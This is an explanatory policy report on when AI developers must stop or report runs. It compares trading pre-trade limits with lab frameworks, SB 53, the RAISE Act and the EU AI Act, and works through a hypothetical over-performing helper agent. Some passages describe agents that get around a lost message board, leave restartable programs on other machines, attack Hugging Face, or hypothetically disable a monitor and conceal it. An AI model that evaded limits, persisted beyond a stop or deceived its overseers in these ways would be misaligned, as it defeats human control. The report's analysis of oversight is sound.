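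The EU also requires checks outside the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), listed as in force on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to run their own pre-trade controls. These controls are valuable because they don't depend on the faulty firm noticing a problem. But a venue can check only the orders sent to it, and its limit for a firm as large as Knight would have to be high.

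Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that these rules apply to algorithmic trading, which excludes software that only chooses where to send an order. Knight's router also decided how to divide each order, so the rules would probably cover it. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published guidance for national authorities on supervising pre-trade controls, testing and governance, which also touches on AI. The guidance is not binding, and the underlying EU trading rules do not explicitly address AI, according to the law firm CMS in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

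### Where the comparison with AI agents is weak

Knight's router repeated one mistake without adapting. If a limit had blocked its orders, it would not have looked for another way to send them. By contrast, the agents in OpenAI's July test set up a new message board within days of losing the old one. A limit on an AI agent therefore has to withstand attempts to get around it.

Disconnecting the router was also enough to end the unwanted trading. Knight still had billions of dollars of shares to dispose of, but the router had left nothing on other machines that could restart the trading. OpenAI's agents did leave things on other machines that could restart their activity, but this doesn't justify delaying a stop, because an agent that keeps running can leave more.

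FINRA suggests in its 2026 report that autonomous AI agents may need new forms of oversight, including tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Numerical limits will be harder to set for agents than for trading. Every order has a price and a size, so a firm can add up its exposure and block further orders once it reaches a chosen total. There is no common unit for the harm an agent's actions can do. A developer can cap the number of network requests an agent makes, but one request that publishes a stolen password may do more damage than 10,000 that download public web pages.

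## The rules that tell AI developers when to stop and whom to inform

AI laboratories still write most of their own conditions for stopping, whereas US brokers must block orders above a preset limit, whatever their managers think of the trade. Recent laws mainly require the laboratories to publish their safety rules and report certain incidents. Almost all of these AI rules, whether voluntary or legal, apply only when a system causes harm, behaves in a forbidden way or reaches a fixed level of dangerous ability, so a component that does far better than expected and harms nobody usually triggers none of them.

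### What triggers the laboratories' own rules

OpenAI's main safety document is its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections.

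The August pause covered only part of the work on Astra. OpenAI began releasing the model, with stronger safeguards, two days after its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. In practice, the threshold placed conditions on the work but did not stop all of it. The company also announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

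People can disagree about what even a fixed threshold requires. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment once a model reached that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked alone for days.

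Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The fourth covers automated research and development, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, reached double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI.

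Doubling the rate is a demanding condition. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective scale, which combines computing power and better methods, by 9 in a year. Double the rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Suppose the actual figure were 30. That is more than three times the forecast, but it amounts to only

log 30 ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.5

years of normal progress in one year, so the threshold would not be met.

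The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets *critical capability levels* for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Its early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold below each level, to leave room for progress before the next test. How much room is needed depends on a forecast of how much models will improve between tests. Suppose a dangerous level corresponds to a score of 80 and models usually gain at most 10 points between tests, so developers set the alert at 70. A model that jumps from 55 to 85 would pass both the alert threshold and the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

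| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | High or Critical ability; severe monitoring alerts | Four capability thresholds; delay is promised only in certain competitive situations | An alert that a model may be near a critical level |
| Models used only internally | Partly covered, with a safety review before internal use | Covered if they pose significantly greater misalignment or automation risks | Large-scale internal use is covered at advanced AI research levels |
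| Who can order a halt | Company leaders; responders can pause a run after a severe alert | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company governance bodies |
| What permits a restart | Safeguards that leaders judge sufficient | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of a significant lead | A safety case that the governance body accepts |

Most of the restart conditions in the table apply to going ahead at all, not specifically to restarting after a stop. None of the three companies has published a score or failure rate that would be enough to decide whether to restart.

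### Models that never leave the laboratory

A helper agent may do all its work inside the company, so a rule that applies only before release won't cover it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers significant internal agents if they substantially extend what the company's models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties in California and the European Union, is narrower. It covers models released outside the company and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight.

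Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and they must include any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so a team that takes two months to decide whether a surprising result matters could publish three months after the test and still comply.

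### Who can stop a run, and how quickly

Company leaders decide whether to halt a whole programme. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on risk. If they justify continuing largely by arguing that competitors' models are as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve. This check is useful because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting.

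Stopping a single run requires a working technical system as well as authority. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can stop any job running a model on the company's research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. If a monitor decides that the job must end, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses further requests. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are refused.

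OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. This should prevent another failure like that of the automatic stop on 20 September. But the 35 seconds begin only once somebody or something has decided to stop. The system stops the model's output, but a program the agent has already started on another machine might keep running. Responders would still have to find such programs, as they did in July.

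### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a simpler rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional commitment.

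The current version attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

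It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that meet the automated research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
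- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their overall protection before continuing.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest. The second promise is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant company. OpenAI has complained that it lacks such evidence about its own rivals.

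Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* magazine that the change was understandable, but he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that causes alarm. There is a reasonable case for flexibility. A company may assign its best safety staff to satisfying the wording of a rule that fits badly, and a rule that looks unreasonable may lose support inside the company. But a flexible policy works only as well as the people using it, and outsiders need some way to tell whether an exception is justified or merely convenient.

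Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It used that freedom in July, when it stopped its cyber evaluations on a suspicion, and again when it later decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to coverage of OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits. These decisions are evidence that a company can act without a binding rule, but nobody outside the company could have required either of them.

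### What developers must report by law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later modifications. Developers must report four types of *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions largely follow California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter.

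The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury caused by theft of, or tampering with, model weights, or by loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
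| RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

Deception of a developer by a model is the only incident in California's definition that can be reportable before anyone is hurt, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

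The term "loss of control" has a narrower meaning in this law than in ordinary speech, because the law's category of that name requires death or bodily injury. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That description alone does not make the incidents reportable.

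SB 53 also imposes some requirements before an incident. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

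California's SB 53 could make a laboratory's own stop rule legally binding, but only if the rule is in the document the law requires. OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework as that document and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 separately. The state may find it much harder to enforce a promise to pause that appears only in a voluntary document.

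Illinois has added an audit requirement for frontier developers. Audits can show whether a company follows its rules, but the requirement does not set a point at which work must stop. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

### Applying the rules to a harmless surprise

In a hypothetical case, a parent agent in a Californian laboratory starts a helper agent to repair software. The helper runs on an unreleased, modified copy of the parent's model. The parent scores 60 per cent on a repair test, and the developers expect the helper to score 50, but it scores 74. The result holds when they repeat the test with new problems and a different grader. The helper stays in its sandbox, follows its instructions and harms nobody.

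| Rule | Must the helper stop? | Must the laboratory report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Not outside the company | The score may call for new safety evaluations, but a repair test does not establish a Critical ability |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts | No | No | The helper did nothing for a monitor to flag |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No | Only if Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater | One helper's score does not meet the automated research threshold |
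| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | The result matters only if an early-warning evaluation reaches its alert threshold |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No incident report | There was no injury, catastrophic harm or deception |
| EU AI Act and code | No | No | There was no serious incident, and the model is not on the market |

So the laboratory may let the helper continue without telling anyone outside. Under SB 53, it might mention the result in its next summary of internal risks, but only if its assessment of catastrophic risk covers the result.

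A few changes to the story would change the answers. If follow-up tests showed that the helper could break into many well-defended systems without human guidance, it might reach OpenAI's Critical level, and OpenAI would need stronger safeguards to continue development. If the helper switched off a monitor and hid this from the developers during ordinary work, California's 15-day reporting period might begin, provided the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. From January, New York would require a report within 72 hours. If the helper broke into another company's servers, the EU code's five-day deadline could apply to a model within its scope. In each case, the duty would depend on what the helper could do, what it did or what harm it caused, and not on the 24-point gap between forecast and score.

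Whether SB 53 covers the helper also depends on the helper's origin. The law counts the computing power used to train the original model, so a modified copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. A small model that the parent trained from scratch could fall below 10²⁶ operations and so outside the law, however well it performed.

### Rules that come close to a surprise trigger

Some rules apply when a forecast fails, though none requires developers to stop for that reason alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers minor updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is the closest match to the invented helper. Such a model is assessed, and the safeguards then depend on whether it has reached High or Critical capability.

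Anthropic's automated research threshold is also based on a forecast, but it applies to AI progress as a whole, which must be twice as fast as expected. The July revision specifies that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A remarkable helper could therefore go unnoticed in the total if it were compensating for slower progress elsewhere.

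In February Anthropic used a test closer to the one in EcoHealth's grant, which compared a new strain with its parent. Anthropic had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold then in force. Opus 4.5 took the place of the parent strain, but exceeding it led to a report, and the margin was not a number.

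Under the EU code, developers have to update their reports on marketed models if they have reason to think that an earlier risk assessment was materially wrong, and a result far from what they predicted could be such a reason. OpenAI's governance framework requires staff to record the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A laboratory could list as one of those conditions any score that differs from the prediction by more than four times the usual forecasting error, but these rules don't require it to.

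OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule out that it has. A surprise should make this rule more likely to apply, because developers whose model beats one forecast by a wide margin have less reason to trust their forecasts of its other abilities. They can act on this only if someone notices that the surprise casts doubt on those other forecasts.

### Should surprise itself require a stop?

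The best argument for a surprise trigger is that a failed forecast undermines the safeguards based on it, even if nothing has gone wrong. The limit on core reactivity rests on the same argument. A surprise trigger also does not require anyone to name the danger beforehand, whereas a fixed threshold for biology or cybersecurity will miss a new ability that belongs to neither category.

If staff write down the forecast and the margin before the test, such a rule is also harder to reinterpret afterwards than a phrase like "significantly exceeds". An independent reviewer could check the result against it with a subtraction and a division.

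The main objection to a stopping rule is that it will raise false alarms. Suppose a laboratory compares 10,000 results a year with forecasts, ten of those results are real jumps that affect safety, and the rule catches eight of them. If the rule also goes off for 0.1 per cent of the harmless results, it will raise about 10 false alarms, and 8 of about 18 alarms will matter. If it goes off for 1 per cent, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and only 8 of about 108 alarms will matter.

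Developers could also weaken the rule without breaking it. In the invented case, a team that predicted 70 instead of 50 and claimed a usual error of 10 points would calculate a surprise of

(74 − 70) ÷ 10 = 0.4

and carry on. Someone outside the team should therefore make or approve the forecast, and the usual error should come from past results. A rule that also requires an explanation for scores far *below* the forecast would discourage teams from always predicting high.

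Surprise is a poor guide to danger in other ways. A helper may be unexpectedly good at a harmless task such as formatting tables, and developers may correctly predict that a model will be able to design a weapon. A surprise rule should therefore cover abilities that could affect safety, and it should supplement fixed thresholds rather than replace them. A laboratory that stops for every large surprise may also fall behind rivals that do not. This is a strong objection to a pause of several months, but pausing one helper for a day would cause little delay.

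On balance, there is a good case for an internal rule that requires a short pause and a written explanation when the gap is large. The helper should restart under its old safeguards only if they are also adequate for its higher ability. OpenAI already has much of what it needs to enforce such a rule. According to Raj, every research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case. The company could withdraw that approval when a score passes the margin, and Control Room would then stop the job.

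The case for reporting every such surprise to a government is weaker. An agency would receive many harmless results and some trade secrets, and it could not interpret most of them without knowing how the laboratory makes its forecasts. A better rule would require the laboratory to report confidentially any large gap it has not explained within, say, seven days. This would produce fewer reports, each about a system that its own developers did not understand.

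### Proposals for response plans

The first published plans for AI emergencies dealt with models already in public use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity and other industries to describe what a developer could do if a released model turned out to be dangerous. The developer could restrict certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a feature or shut the model down. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access, set up teams to prepare these measures, and warn business customers that a service might change or stop.

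The range of options is still useful, because a developer whose only choice is a full shutdown will hesitate to use it. For the invented helper, smaller steps could include removing one tool, running fewer copies or letting it run only while a person watches. But the proposal mainly covered customers' access to released models. An internal agent can affect the company's own research and computers before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

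Later work has focused on *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. A RAND Europe report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025), covers detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Escalation deserves attention because it is where OpenAI's response failed in May and June.

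*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, distinguishes degrees of loss of control, from limited deviations to a situation that people cannot reverse. It recommends that developers prevent loss of control by deciding in advance where to use a system, what tools and resources it has, and what it may do with them. These limits do not depend on predicting the system's ability correctly, so they particularly suit a component that has just exceeded its forecast. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* covers the response, including containment and recovery.

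OpenAI now has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess the severity of a possible incident, investigate its cause and extent, contain it and check whether the law requires a report. Alerts can come from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. METR has proposed adding investigators who do not work for the company.

The helper that scored 74 would probably not trigger any of these plans. To cover it, a laboratory would have to add unexplained results to the list of events that open a case, give them a severity level, and name the person who must explain the result or stop the helper.
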